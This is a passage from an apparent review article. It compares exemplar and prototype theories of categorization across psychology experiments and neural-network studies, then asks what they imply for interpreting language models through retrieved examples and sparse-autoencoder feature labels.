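Like merging, lowering the sensitivity, c, can make an exemplar model behave like a prototype model. When c is 0.1 instead of 1, both models give A a probability of 0.45 for the probe at 8.5, although the exemplar model still stores all six members. At this c, similarity falls almost linearly with distance, so only the average distance to a category's members matters. For B, that average equals the distance to the average member, and for A it is close (4.83 against 4.5). When c is 3, the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.95 and the prototype model gives 0.002.

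In *Abstraction and Generalization*, Kuncheva compared formal models of categories on three artificial and three natural sets of categories. The varying abstraction model did well on categories that called for different amounts of abstraction, but so did an exemplar model with an adjusted sensitivity, so an exemplar model can apparently get much of the benefit of a summary without storing one.

Another parameter makes the two theories even harder to separate. Rosseel and De Schryver describe an extension of the exemplar model that makes choices more decisive, usually by raising each category's total similarity to a power. With c at 0.1 and a power of 10, the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.13, almost the same as the prototype model's original 0.12. Either theory could explain a person judging this probe to be an A about one time in eight. Testing more probes would help, because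 a setting that matches the other theory's prediction for one probe may not match it for others. Rosseel and De Schryver tried three variants of the exemplar model on one set of human judgments, and all fit the same critical pattern poorly.

Researchers can build different forms of storage into neural networks and still get similar behaviour. In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that compare each picture's activation with a set of learned centres. The prototype version had one centre for each of ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The exemplar version had one for every training picture, or 5,000 per category. With the better of their two network designs, the prototype version classified 92.3% of new pictures correctly on average, and the exemplar version 92.1%. A version with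 an intermediate number of centres reached 92.5%, and an ordinary network 92.3%.

These accuracy figures don't distinguish the network with 10 centres from the one with 50,000. The versions differed more in how well they matched people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. The exemplar version's centres start at the training pictures' positions in the untrained network, but training can move them, so this version isn't a literal memory either.

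A system can output a summary that it never stored. Hintzman's *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986) simulated a memory that keeps only a separate trace of every experience. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns their combined content. Given only the name of a category, the simulation returned an abstracted prototype. On the number line, a cue that activated A's three members equally would return their average, 4, which is not stored. A cue near 8.5 would return something very close to 9. The output can therefore look like a summary or an example depending on the cue as well as on what the memory contains.

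### Memorizers that seem to learn classes first

The order in which a network learns doesn't always tell us whether it relies on remembered cases. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows that a network can pick up the general pattern before the individual cases and still be building that pattern out of remembered cases.

They were responding to a study by Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning, who followed GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, through its training. Jian and Manning looked at which words the model predicted after verbs such as "give" and "sell", and after verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk". The predictions began to differ between these two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ among verbs of the same class. A simple model based on word counts showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 was biased towards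 learning abstractions first.

Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same tests to two simulated learners that have no representation of verb classes. Each learner estimates a verb's probabilities only from that verb's data, so nothing it learns about "give" can affect "sell". The artificial data had classes of 35 and 36 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words. In one setting, all verbs shared 10 of these, verbs in the same class shared another 25, and the other 15 were mostly the verb's own. The researchers varied the overlaps and the strength of the preferences to create 108 settings, and ran each with 50 random seeds.

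The simpler learner has no noise. It starts by treating all words as equally likely and moves smoothly towards each verb's true probabilities:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true probabilities

Here α is the learner's progress, which rises to 1. In 85% of the 5,400 runs, the class differences appeared before the differences between individual verbs. The order was reversed in 12%, and neither kind of difference was detectable in the rest.

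A learner that treats every verb separately gets this result because of how the tests work. The learner passes the test for classes when at least 10% of the verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other one. This depends only on the ranking of the distances, so the learner can pass even when all of them are tiny. The test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a threshold of 0.01 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Without noise, the ranking is usually right almost from the start, while the distances take time to reach the threshold. The exceptions to the class-first order were mainly settings where the classes differed little and the strength of preferences varied a lot.

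The other learner sees actual words, one at a time for each verb, and estimates the probability of each word as

(count + k) / (n + 1,000k)

where n is the number of words seen after that verb. The smoothing parameter k acts like k imaginary sightings of every word before learning begins. If k is 0.01, a single real sighting raises a word's estimated probability from 0.1% to about 9%. If k is 1, the same sighting raises it only to 0.2%. A small k therefore makes the learner jump to whatever it happens to see first.

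| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

Changing k alone was enough to reverse the order in most runs, although the learner remained a memorizer. As k grows without limit, the random jumps disappear and this learner follows the same path as the noiseless one. Houghton and Kapatsinski also tried a version in which some verbs were much more common than others. The order still reversed, but only at a k of about 3 to 5.

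These simulations undermine the inference about GPT-2 but don't show that its conclusion is wrong. Houghton and Kapatsinski say that transformers such as GPT-2 might still learn abstractions first. Their data are also synthetic, with two verb classes rather than Jian and Manning's four. The name "memorizer" is questionable too, because the second learner keeps a tally for each verb, not a record of each sentence, and so summarises everything it has seen about "give". It stores exemplars if the items are verbs, but something more like prototypes if the items are occurrences of verbs.

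Houghton and Kapatsinski also question the whole distinction, because part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell" but not with "go". A network that learns how "give" behaves therefore learns something about its class, and may not store the class separately.

### Form of explanation and form of storage

This limits what we can conclude when an explanation works. If an auditor predicts a language model's behaviour well after reading retrieved passages, the model still need not contain those passages or anything like a list of cases. Researchers chose the texts available for retrieval, and the model may never have seen some of them in training. The passages can still be informative if similar activations in the model lead to similar behaviour, whatever the reason.

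Success with feature labels is no better as evidence of storage, because a direction can be present in a set of activations without being a separate thing that the network learned. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses "abstraction" for the degree to which a concept has the same direction in different contexts, such as whether the step from "queen" to "king" is parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Perfectly parallel steps score 1, but so would a bare list of four points at the corners of a square. The direction would be real and might be useful for prediction, even though the list contained only four cases.

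To show that a network acts on a direction, researchers have to change the direction and observe the output. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether to explain the network to a person with examples or a summary. If a network only memorized cases but those cases fell into compact groups, someone could oversee it quite well with a summary. A network that used only averages might be easier to understand from a few typical examples.

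To compare the two forms, researchers need test items on which their predictions differ. On the number line, a probe at 1.5 doesn't help, because both models favor A, the exemplar model with a probability of 0.96 and the prototype model with 0.88. Probes at 8.5 and 4 do distinguish the models. At 4, the exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.26, while the prototype model gives it 0.88. If only one test item in twenty is like these, an overseer with the summary can get all of them wrong and still score 95%.

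## Laboratory studies of how people learn and use categories

Psychologists have used test items of this kind for decades. In a typical experiment, people learn to sort invented or unfamiliar things into categories, then classify new ones without feedback. The researchers test whether an exemplar model or a prototype model better matches people's answers.

### An average that nobody saw

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele published a study in which people learned to classify random patterns of dots. They made each category by moving the dots of one original pattern in different ways. Participants saw only the distorted patterns during training, not the originals. In a later test, they classified the originals about as well as the patterns they had studied, and better than new distortions. Diamond and Carey (1990), in *On the Acquisition of Pattern Encoding Skills*, later used random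 dot patterns to compare children with adults.

This result could arise because people store an average, but an exemplar model can also predict it. Nosofsky and Johansen explain that the prototype resembles many studied items, while a studied item may closely resemble only itself.

Suppose some invented animals have eight features with two possible values each, and the prototypes of categories A and B differ in all eight. People study four members of each category. Each member differs from its prototype in two features, and no two members of the same category differ from the prototype in the same feature. If every mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.7, the exemplar model assigns A's prototype, which nobody has studied, to A with a probability of 0.81. It assigns a studied member of A to A with a probability of only about 0.7.

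A better test compares studied animals with new ones equally far from the prototype. If all features count equally, the prototype model predicts no difference. The exemplar model predicts that people will do slightly better on the animals they studied.

### Small categories and memorising

Medin and Schaffer tested their exemplar theory with very small categories of simple shapes or faces. Each item had four features, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. Other researchers have since used this set many times.

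| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

Category A's prototype is 1111 and B's is 0000, although B's members are evenly split on the second feature. A prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier than 1010, because 1110 is close to A's prototype while 1010 is halfway between the two prototypes. An exemplar model predicts the opposite, because 1010 differs in only one feature from two members of A and from none in B, while 1110 differs in only one feature from two members of B.

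If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the prototype model assigns 1110 to category A with probability 0.92 and 1010 with probability 0.50. The exemplar model gives 0.71 for 1110 and 0.85 for 1010. Medin and Schaffer's participants made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, as the exemplar model predicts.

J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that categories like these almost force people to memorise. On average, two members of A differ in 2 of the 4 features, and a member of A differs from a member of B in 2.35, so knowing what a typical member looks like hardly helps. People also see the same nine items over and over. In 1998 Smith and Minda followed participants throughout learning. The exemplar model fit better even at the start when the categories were small and poorly separated, but with larger, better separated categories the prototype model had a strong early advantage,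 which slowly faded.

In their textbook *Theories of Concept Representation*, Graham and Griffin add that people rarely learn everyday categories this way, since hardly anyone spends much time studying individual squirrels or chairs.

### The case against exemplars alone

Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, argue that exemplar theory can't fully explain how people or animals categorize. Part of their argument is that a new item can match a prototype exactly but can't be close to every member of a spread-out category. If people or animals compare items with stored members, their willingness to accept an item should therefore level off near the centre of the category.

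Macaques that learned families of shapes didn't show this levelling off. They accepted the unseen prototypes almost every time. The prototype model fit the results closely, but the exemplar model's predictions were often off by about 10%. An exemplar model can often imitate a prototype model if its sensitivity is low enough, but the researchers tried and failed to improve its fit to these results.

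Smith and colleagues also describe categories with exceptions, members that look as if they belong to the other category. After about 15,000 trials with four exceptions, one macaque still put them in the wrong category. People and pigeons made the same mistake early in a similar task. With more training they learned the exceptions, as did the other two macaques, and the exemplar model then fit better for people and pigeons. Smith and colleagues think the early trials matter more, because a monkey could not survive thousands of failures to recognise an unusual eagle. This is a reasonable argument about evolution, but it matters less for people who have time to train.

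In Smith's simulations, learners that used prototypes classified 84% of items correctly on average, compared with 80% for learners that used exemplars. The size and direction of this gap depend on the categories. If two categories have the same average, prototypes can't be used to distinguish them, but memorising works well. Macaques learning such categories were only 75% accurate after thousands of trials, which suggests that they memorise cases poorly. Smith and colleagues still give exemplars a role, saying that people tend to memorise the members of small categories and form abstractions for large ones.

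### Rocks and their near-copies

Robert Nosofsky, who developed the standard exemplar model, has answered some of these objections with experiments on photographs of rocks. In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) chose conditions that should favour prototypes. They used real categories, with nine training examples of each. They also tested participants again a week later, because earlier work had suggested that people forget individual examples sooner than the prototype.

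The 58 people who completed the experiment learned to sort 90 rocks into ten types, such as granite and pumice, over 540 trials with feedback. For each type, the tests added three new rocks and three near-copies of studied rocks. To make a near-copy, the researchers rotated a photograph, made it slightly lighter or darker, and trimmed the rock's outline.

Participants did best on the rocks they had studied, next best on the near-copies and worst on the ordinary new rocks, both immediately and after a week. All three kinds of rock were about equally far from the prototypes, so a pure prototype model can't explain the differences. A model that adds rote memory for some studied rocks can explain why people did best on the studied rocks, but not why near-copies were easier than other new rocks.

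The exemplar model fit the answers far better overall, but it predicted too many errors on the ordinary new rocks. The results for the near-copies show that people use their memory of a particular case when a new one closely matches it. They are weaker evidence of how people classify a rock that doesn't look much like any they have studied.

In a later experiment, reported in *Retention of Exemplar-Specific Information in Learning of Real-World High-Dimensional Categories*, Nosofsky and Meagher (2022) also asked people whether they had seen each rock before. The 82 participants had learned to sort 180 rocks as igneous, metamorphic or sedimentary. The table shows how often they called a rock "old" and how often each model predicted they would.

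| Type of rock | People | Prototype model | Clustering model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied rock that has a near-copy | 57% | 43% | 45% | 56% |
| Near-copy | 41% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| Ordinary new rock | 36% | 43% | 42% | 36% |

The prototype model was unlikely to do well here because it stored only one average for each of three broad classes. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues had already found that these classes are disorganised and dispersed, in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*. The clustering model was a stronger alternative because it can store several averages per class, but it predicted almost no difference between a studied rock and its near-copy.

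The exemplar model also fit imperfectly, because it treated all the studied rocks as about equally recognisable when some were much easier to recognise than others. The fit improved when the researchers also accounted for how distinctive each rock's features were. The results show that people retain details of individual rocks, but they support an exemplar theory of *classification* only if people use the same memories to classify, which Nosofsky and Meagher assume.

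### Both kinds of memory in one task

People may also store both examples and averages (prototypes). *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) looked for signs of both in 29 people who learned two species of cartoon animal while in a brain scanner. The animals had eight features with two possible values each, and every studied animal differed from its species' prototype in two of them. Participants alternated between studying labelled animals and classifying old and new ones, then took a longer test at the end.

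During learning, participants correctly classified 83% of the studied animals, compared with 77% of new animals at the same distance from the prototype. An exemplar model predicts this advantage for studied animals. By the final test, the difference was no longer significant.

The researchers also fitted both models to each person's answers. In the first half of learning, the models fit about equally well for 66% of participants. The prototype model fit better for 56% of participants in the second half and for 66% in the final test.

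Bowman and colleagues used the fitted models to calculate how similar each test animal was to the prototypes and to the studied animals, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with either measure. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, which help link related experiences, tracked similarity to the prototypes. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex, which help keep memories distinct, tracked similarity to the studied animals. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained.

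The separation is less clean than this suggests. During learning, the two "prototype" regions didn't follow the prototype model significantly better than the exemplar model. The researchers also don't know why the exemplar signals disappeared, but suggest that memories of individual animals may have weakened once participants stopped studying them, or that participants used their strongest knowledge when they knew the test was the last one.

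Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, gave 71 students a direct reason to memorise by asking them to learn which background scene went with each of eight cartoon animals. Four of the scenes were forests and four were mountains, and the animals in each group were variations on one prototype, but nobody told the students this. After 200 study trials, the students chose the right scene 64% of the time. They then took a surprise test on whether old and new animals lived in forests or mountains.

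The students chose the right habitat for 68% of the studied animals and 60% of the new ones. They did better on the two unseen prototypes than on the animals they had studied. A prototype model fit best for 58% of the students and an exemplar model for 20%. Both models fit one student about equally well, and neither fit the remaining 21% better than chance. Houser and colleagues had expected people to rely more on exemplars after this kind of training.

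These percentages are less certain than they look, because the researchers counted one model as fitting better whenever chance would produce so large a difference in fit less than 25% of the time. The instruction to memorise may also have affected the results. In an earlier study with the same animals and ordinary feedback training, the prototype model fit best for 73% of people and the exemplar model for 10%. Houser and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly in a second experiment with 135 students. They again found a shift towards exemplars after memorising, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

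### Half a million judgments of photographs

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories that most people already know, such as cats and trucks. About 50 people classified each photograph, so the researchers could measure how people's answers were split among the categories and test how well each model predicted that split.

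Prototype and exemplar models both use distances between items, but nobody can measure the distances between photographs in a person's mind. Battleday and colleagues used computer vision to estimate them. In some tests, they used each photograph's activations in a trained image classifier as its position, and adjusted the weight of each dimension to fit people's answers. The prototype models compared a photograph with ten category averages, and the exemplar model compared it with 1,000 photographs from each category.

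The team's accounts of the result differ. The abstract of the 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, states that prototype models "outperform" exemplar models. The results section more cautiously reports that the two kinds of model perform about equally well on average, although the best model for each set of image representations is a prototype model. The 2020 article concludes only that prototype models can "perform comparably" to exemplar models.

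The later wording is safer. In the article's test of how often a model predicts people's second most common answer, the best prototype model beat the exemplar model by only 2 percentage points. The networks' training may also have given prototype models an advantage, because it pushed the networks to arrange the photographs so that simple boundaries separate the categories. With raw pixels, prototype models still did about as well as exemplar models, but neither kind predicted people's answers well. The 1,000 photographs per category are also only a stand-in for the cats and trucks that participants remember.

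The article also reports simulations that may explain why exemplar models do so well in the laboratory. When categories are complicated and have only a few dimensions, exemplar models gain an advantage as they get more training examples. With many dimensions, the two kinds of model do equally well. Most laboratory items vary along only a few dimensions, compared with hundreds for photographs.

The choice of image representation affected the predictions much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. With a good representation, ten averages can predict human judgments about as well as 10,000 examples. Data from the 10,000 photographs can't determine whether people store prototypes or exemplars.

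Many researchers now accept that people use several systems to categorize things, according to Graham and Griffin. Someone can know that dogs have four legs and also remember the family dog. Researchers now mostly disagree about how much each kind of knowledge contributes, and when.

### A correct rule and a misleading likeness

Experiments that give people a rule in words are especially relevant to feature explanations because labels often work like rules. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks published the best-known ones in 1991. In one version, an imaginary animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it was a Digger. People practised the rule on eight drawings and then classified eight new ones. Each new drawing matched an old one except for the spots, and sometimes this difference put the animal in the other category.

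The rule always gave the right answer, so people didn't need to remember the old drawings. But they were slower or less accurate when a new animal belonged to a different category from the old one it closely resembled. In his doctoral thesis, Allen reports that people usually noticed their mistakes at once, which suggests that they hadn't abandoned the rule. The effect disappeared when he replaced the drawings with written lists of features.

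Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found a flaw in this design. Suppose people check legs, then body, then spots. If the first two features indicate the same category, changing the spots makes no difference. If they indicate different categories, the category depends on the spots, so changing the spots changes it. The misleading animals therefore always required a third check and the others didn't, which could explain the errors without any memory of the twins. The misleading animals also never included the easiest ones, on which all three features indicated the same category.

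Thibaut and Gelaes corrected both problems and tested 24 students. Errors fell to 10% on misleading animals and 6% on the others, a difference that was not significant. They then made the twins more alike by changing the shape of the body instead of the spots. A new group of 20 students made errors on 45% of the misleading animals and 3% of the others. These students had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout, though they had been asked to answer as quickly as possible. So likeness can override a correct rule, but it seems the likeness has to be very close.

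Similarity can also affect people who make few errors. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, describe experiments in which new items resembled old ones only in features that the rule didn't mention. People misclassified 5% to 9% of the items. But when an item fit the rule, they confirmed this faster if it also looked like the items they had studied. The effect persisted when they received feedback after every answer.

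### Predictions for explanations

These participants formed categories in memory, and none of them judged a machine from an explanation. An auditor who judges a network this way can keep the passages or labels on screen. The auditor also wants to know how the network treats an input, which may differ from the correct classification. The predictions that follow are inferences from the category experiments and would need separate tests.

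If a feature responds to a few narrow kinds of input, a handful of examples should work well, because an auditor can compare a new input with each of them. A good label should be more useful when the feature responds to hundreds of varied inputs with a common theme. Examples might still lead the auditor to the theme, since most of the students in Houser and colleagues' study seem to have formed a summary even though their task was to memorise. An auditor who sees only passages may therefore judge by a summary too, which could be worse than a tested label.

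Retrieved examples should explain exceptions better than learned features do, but only if the examples shown include the exceptions. Even then, an auditor who saw a headline with a pun on "revolting" among nine about marches might dismiss it as noise, much as people and pigeons at first put exceptions in the wrong category. Marking the headline as unusual or showing several like it might help.

People tend to learn exceptions late, so experience could help with them. An auditor who had worked on the same model for months might remember odd cases that a newcomer would miss. But Allen suggests that similarity to earlier cases may matter more with practice, so experts might be more easily misled by an input that looks familiar. User studies with novices would not show either effect.

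A close likeness could also mislead an auditor who has a correct label. Suppose the label is "names of musicians" and one example is an album review that names the singer. The auditor must predict the feature's response to an almost identical review that names only the record company. The label implies a weak response, but the likeness may lead the auditor to predict a strong one. The risk is probably greater with pictures than with text, given that Allen found no effect with written lists of features. But ordinary prose is more distinctive than a list, so it may still mislead the auditor.

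Examples could also make a label seem narrower than it is. Brooks and Hannah's *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"* found that familiar-looking features influenced people's classifications more than new-looking ones that fit the rule equally well. If every example under the label "names of musicians" names a pop singer, an auditor may not expect the network's feature to respond to a cellist's name.

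Teaching studies have tested a similar combination by giving learners pictures of rocks with descriptions of their features. According to *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, the results are inconclusive. Descriptions can point learners to the features that distinguish types of rock, but they can also lead learners to neglect everything the descriptions leave out.

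## Inspection of trained networks: what examples and labels leave out

In the category experiments, researchers chose examples that belonged to the category and wrote rules that were always right. But an overseer of a neural network may see stored texts that leave out the inputs a unit responds to most, or a label that is wrong. Researchers can look for these faults without recruiting overseers, by comparing an explanation with what the network computes.

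### One neuron, three meanings

A well-known warning about top-activating examples comes from a study of BERT, a 2018 Google language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: one of Quora questions, two of Wikipedia text, and one of novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's last layer. Then they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for each of a random selection of neurons.

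Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret within any one collection of text, but its top-activating sentences followed a different pattern in each. Among the Quora questions, they asked what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and bags. Three auditors who each saw only one of these collections would probably have confidently given the neuron three different labels.

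Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets but only 14% of the random sets. They also both found one in 82% of the top sets for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights. Top examples can therefore look coherent even when nobody has reason to think the direction matters to the network.

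A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose every sentence has two coordinates, one for music and one for dates, and a neuron's value is their sum. One collection has sentences at (5, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), and another has them at (0, 5), (0, 4) and (1, 0). The neuron's top two sentences are about music in the first collection and about dates in the second, but their values are 5 and 4 in both. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their four collections occupied different regions of the activation space. Nearby sentences also tended to have similar content, so the sentences furthest out in any direction often shared a theme. The annotators may also have read some patterns into the sentences, since one found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

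For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range in all four collections. In any single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed such a pattern, so most of the patterns a researcher would have found in one collection did not hold in all four.

This is a bigger problem for explaining a neuron than for explaining one activation. Nearest-neighbour retrieval relies on nearby sentences having similar content, which they did here, and it doesn't require a direction to mean the same thing everywhere.

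Even within one collection, top examples show very little of a neuron's range. The top ten of the 198,085 sentences from novels are 0.005% of the total, and all come from the high end of that range. Unsurprisingly, Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on top examples miss many weaker cases.

### Changing the texts for learned features

The BERT study examined raw neurons, before sparse autoencoders became common. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on learned features from two language models. Their four collections were the Pile (a large mixture of texts), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. In each experiment, language models wrote and scored labels for about 250 features, much as in Paulo and colleagues' procedure.

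The scores of individual features changed a lot across the four collections, although the average scores changed little. For the smaller model, average scores on detection, the task of picking out the texts that activate a feature, ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. Stable differences between features accounted for just 15% of the variation in scores for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one.

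Some of this variation may be real, since a feature for programming code should do badly on Wikipedia. But that can't easily explain the difference between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. On a test of predicting activity token by token, the ten features that scored best on the Pile overlapped with the ten that scored best on C4 less than chance would predict. Drawing new examples from the same collection also changed the rankings.

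The labels' wording stayed similar throughout, at least by automatic measures of text similarity, so the result doesn't show that learned features change their apparent meaning as much as neuron 221 does. But it suggests that a high score from one set of examples gives auditors little extra reason to trust a label.

Researchers can also depend less on a collection by trying every token in the model's vocabulary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that places each token in a short frame, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature. They score the resulting label with

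score = 2AB / (A + B)

where A is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and B is the share of near misses that don't. A label that is far too broad might have an A of 1 and a B of 0.2, which gives a score of only 0.33. After several rounds of revision, labels that started from single tokens scored 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for labels that started from stored top examples. The short frames presumably work less well for features that need a long context.

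### The case for learned features

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2024, reports evidence that features can keep their meaning across different kinds of input, whereas neuron 221's apparent meaning changed between Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic trained the dictionaries only on text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to images of the bridge. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some responded to both concrete cases and abstract discussions of a concept, such as insecure code and a text about security vulnerabilities.

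The researchers tested how specific some of these features were by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. Ratings ran from 0, for an irrelevant description, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the text. The researchers had chosen features that were easy to interpret, so this part of the study shows that specific features exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Their comparison of random features with random neurons is better evidence that features are generally more interpretable than neurons.

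"Scaling Monosemanticity" acknowledges that its set of features is incomplete and that it has no rigorous way to check whether those features capture the model's computations. In its largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Incomplete lists and compound features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders don't produce a canonical list of features, whatever the size of the dictionary. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Such a list would help overseers by identifying the network's real building blocks.

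Small dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues moved features between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

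Larger dictionaries have a different problem, because training rewards them for combining features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but each shape needs two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape (such as "blue square"), needs only one at a time.

Suppose the activation for a blue square is (1, 1), with one axis for blue and one for square. Separate features for blue and square reconstruct it with a total strength of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the axes reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, so it has a lower sparsity penalty. An auditor who searched the nine-feature dictionary for "blue" would find three features that each combine blue with a shape, and none for blue alone, even though the network represents colour separately from shape.

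Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts are therefore informative, but they captured only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. The study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

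### Same network, different features

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. Two auditors could therefore get different lists of features for the same activation without either list being wrong.

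This may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others were mostly rare and responded to surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. As a group, these others occupied much the same region of the activation space from run to run, so the runs seem to divide up similar information in different ways. An auditor with the resources to train a second dictionary could compare it with the first and be more cautious about features that appear in only one.

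Whether a dictionary has a useful feature for a behaviour can depend on its training texts. Kissane and colleagues (*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, 2024) studied how a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refuses harmful requests. They calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They trained two dictionaries with the same settings, one on the Pile and one on conversations with chatbots, and tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each.

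One feature from the chat dictionary did better than 32 features from the Pile dictionary. The chat feature responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the most important Pile features responded to line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. An auditor who saw it labelled that way would have little reason to connect it with refusals.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary on each set of texts, so random starting values may account for part of the gap. But their result resembles what happened when Balasubramanian and Feizi's store had too few legal documents. Both forms of explanation depend on someone choosing suitable texts.

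### What a feature does to the output

Labels written from activating texts describe what triggers a feature, which may be a poor guide to how the feature changes what the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in texts about business and competition. Strengthening it makes the model more likely to write about war. The connection makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but a reader of the label "business competition" would probably not predict it.

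They tested two ways to write labels from a feature's effect. One applies the model's own output step directly to the feature's direction d:

token scores = W · norm(d)

Here W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, and norm rescales the direction as the model would. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. The other method runs the model on ordinary texts with the feature set to a high strength and records which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

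To test the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened three features one at a time, generating a set of texts for each, and asked a language model which set matched a given label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, the model chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from top-activating texts and 56.5% of the time with labels from the first output method. Labels from activating texts were usually better at predicting what triggers a feature, and combinations of both kinds did best overall.

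The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41%. For 23%, they described different parts of a fuller meaning, and for another 23% the output label was more general. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

Liu and colleagues found a larger mismatch, with input and output labels differing in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable labels for both. However, that figure includes cases like their example of a feature that responds to cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", a link many readers could have guessed. They propose adding a third label that explains the link, such as "turns mentions of cats into affectionate language". The third label seems useful for auditors who want to predict behaviour, though it makes the explanation longer.

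Output labels can also correct a mistake caused by searching too few texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as "dead" because no text in its dataset had activated them. They wrote new prompts from the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from another part of the network. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token. An auditor relying on top examples from the original dataset might have concluded that the features did nothing.

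In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe a feature without using any texts. They compare the vector that detects the feature with the model's input tokens, and they compare the direction the feature adds with the model's output tokens. They also calculate how the feature affects the next layer's attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier tokens.

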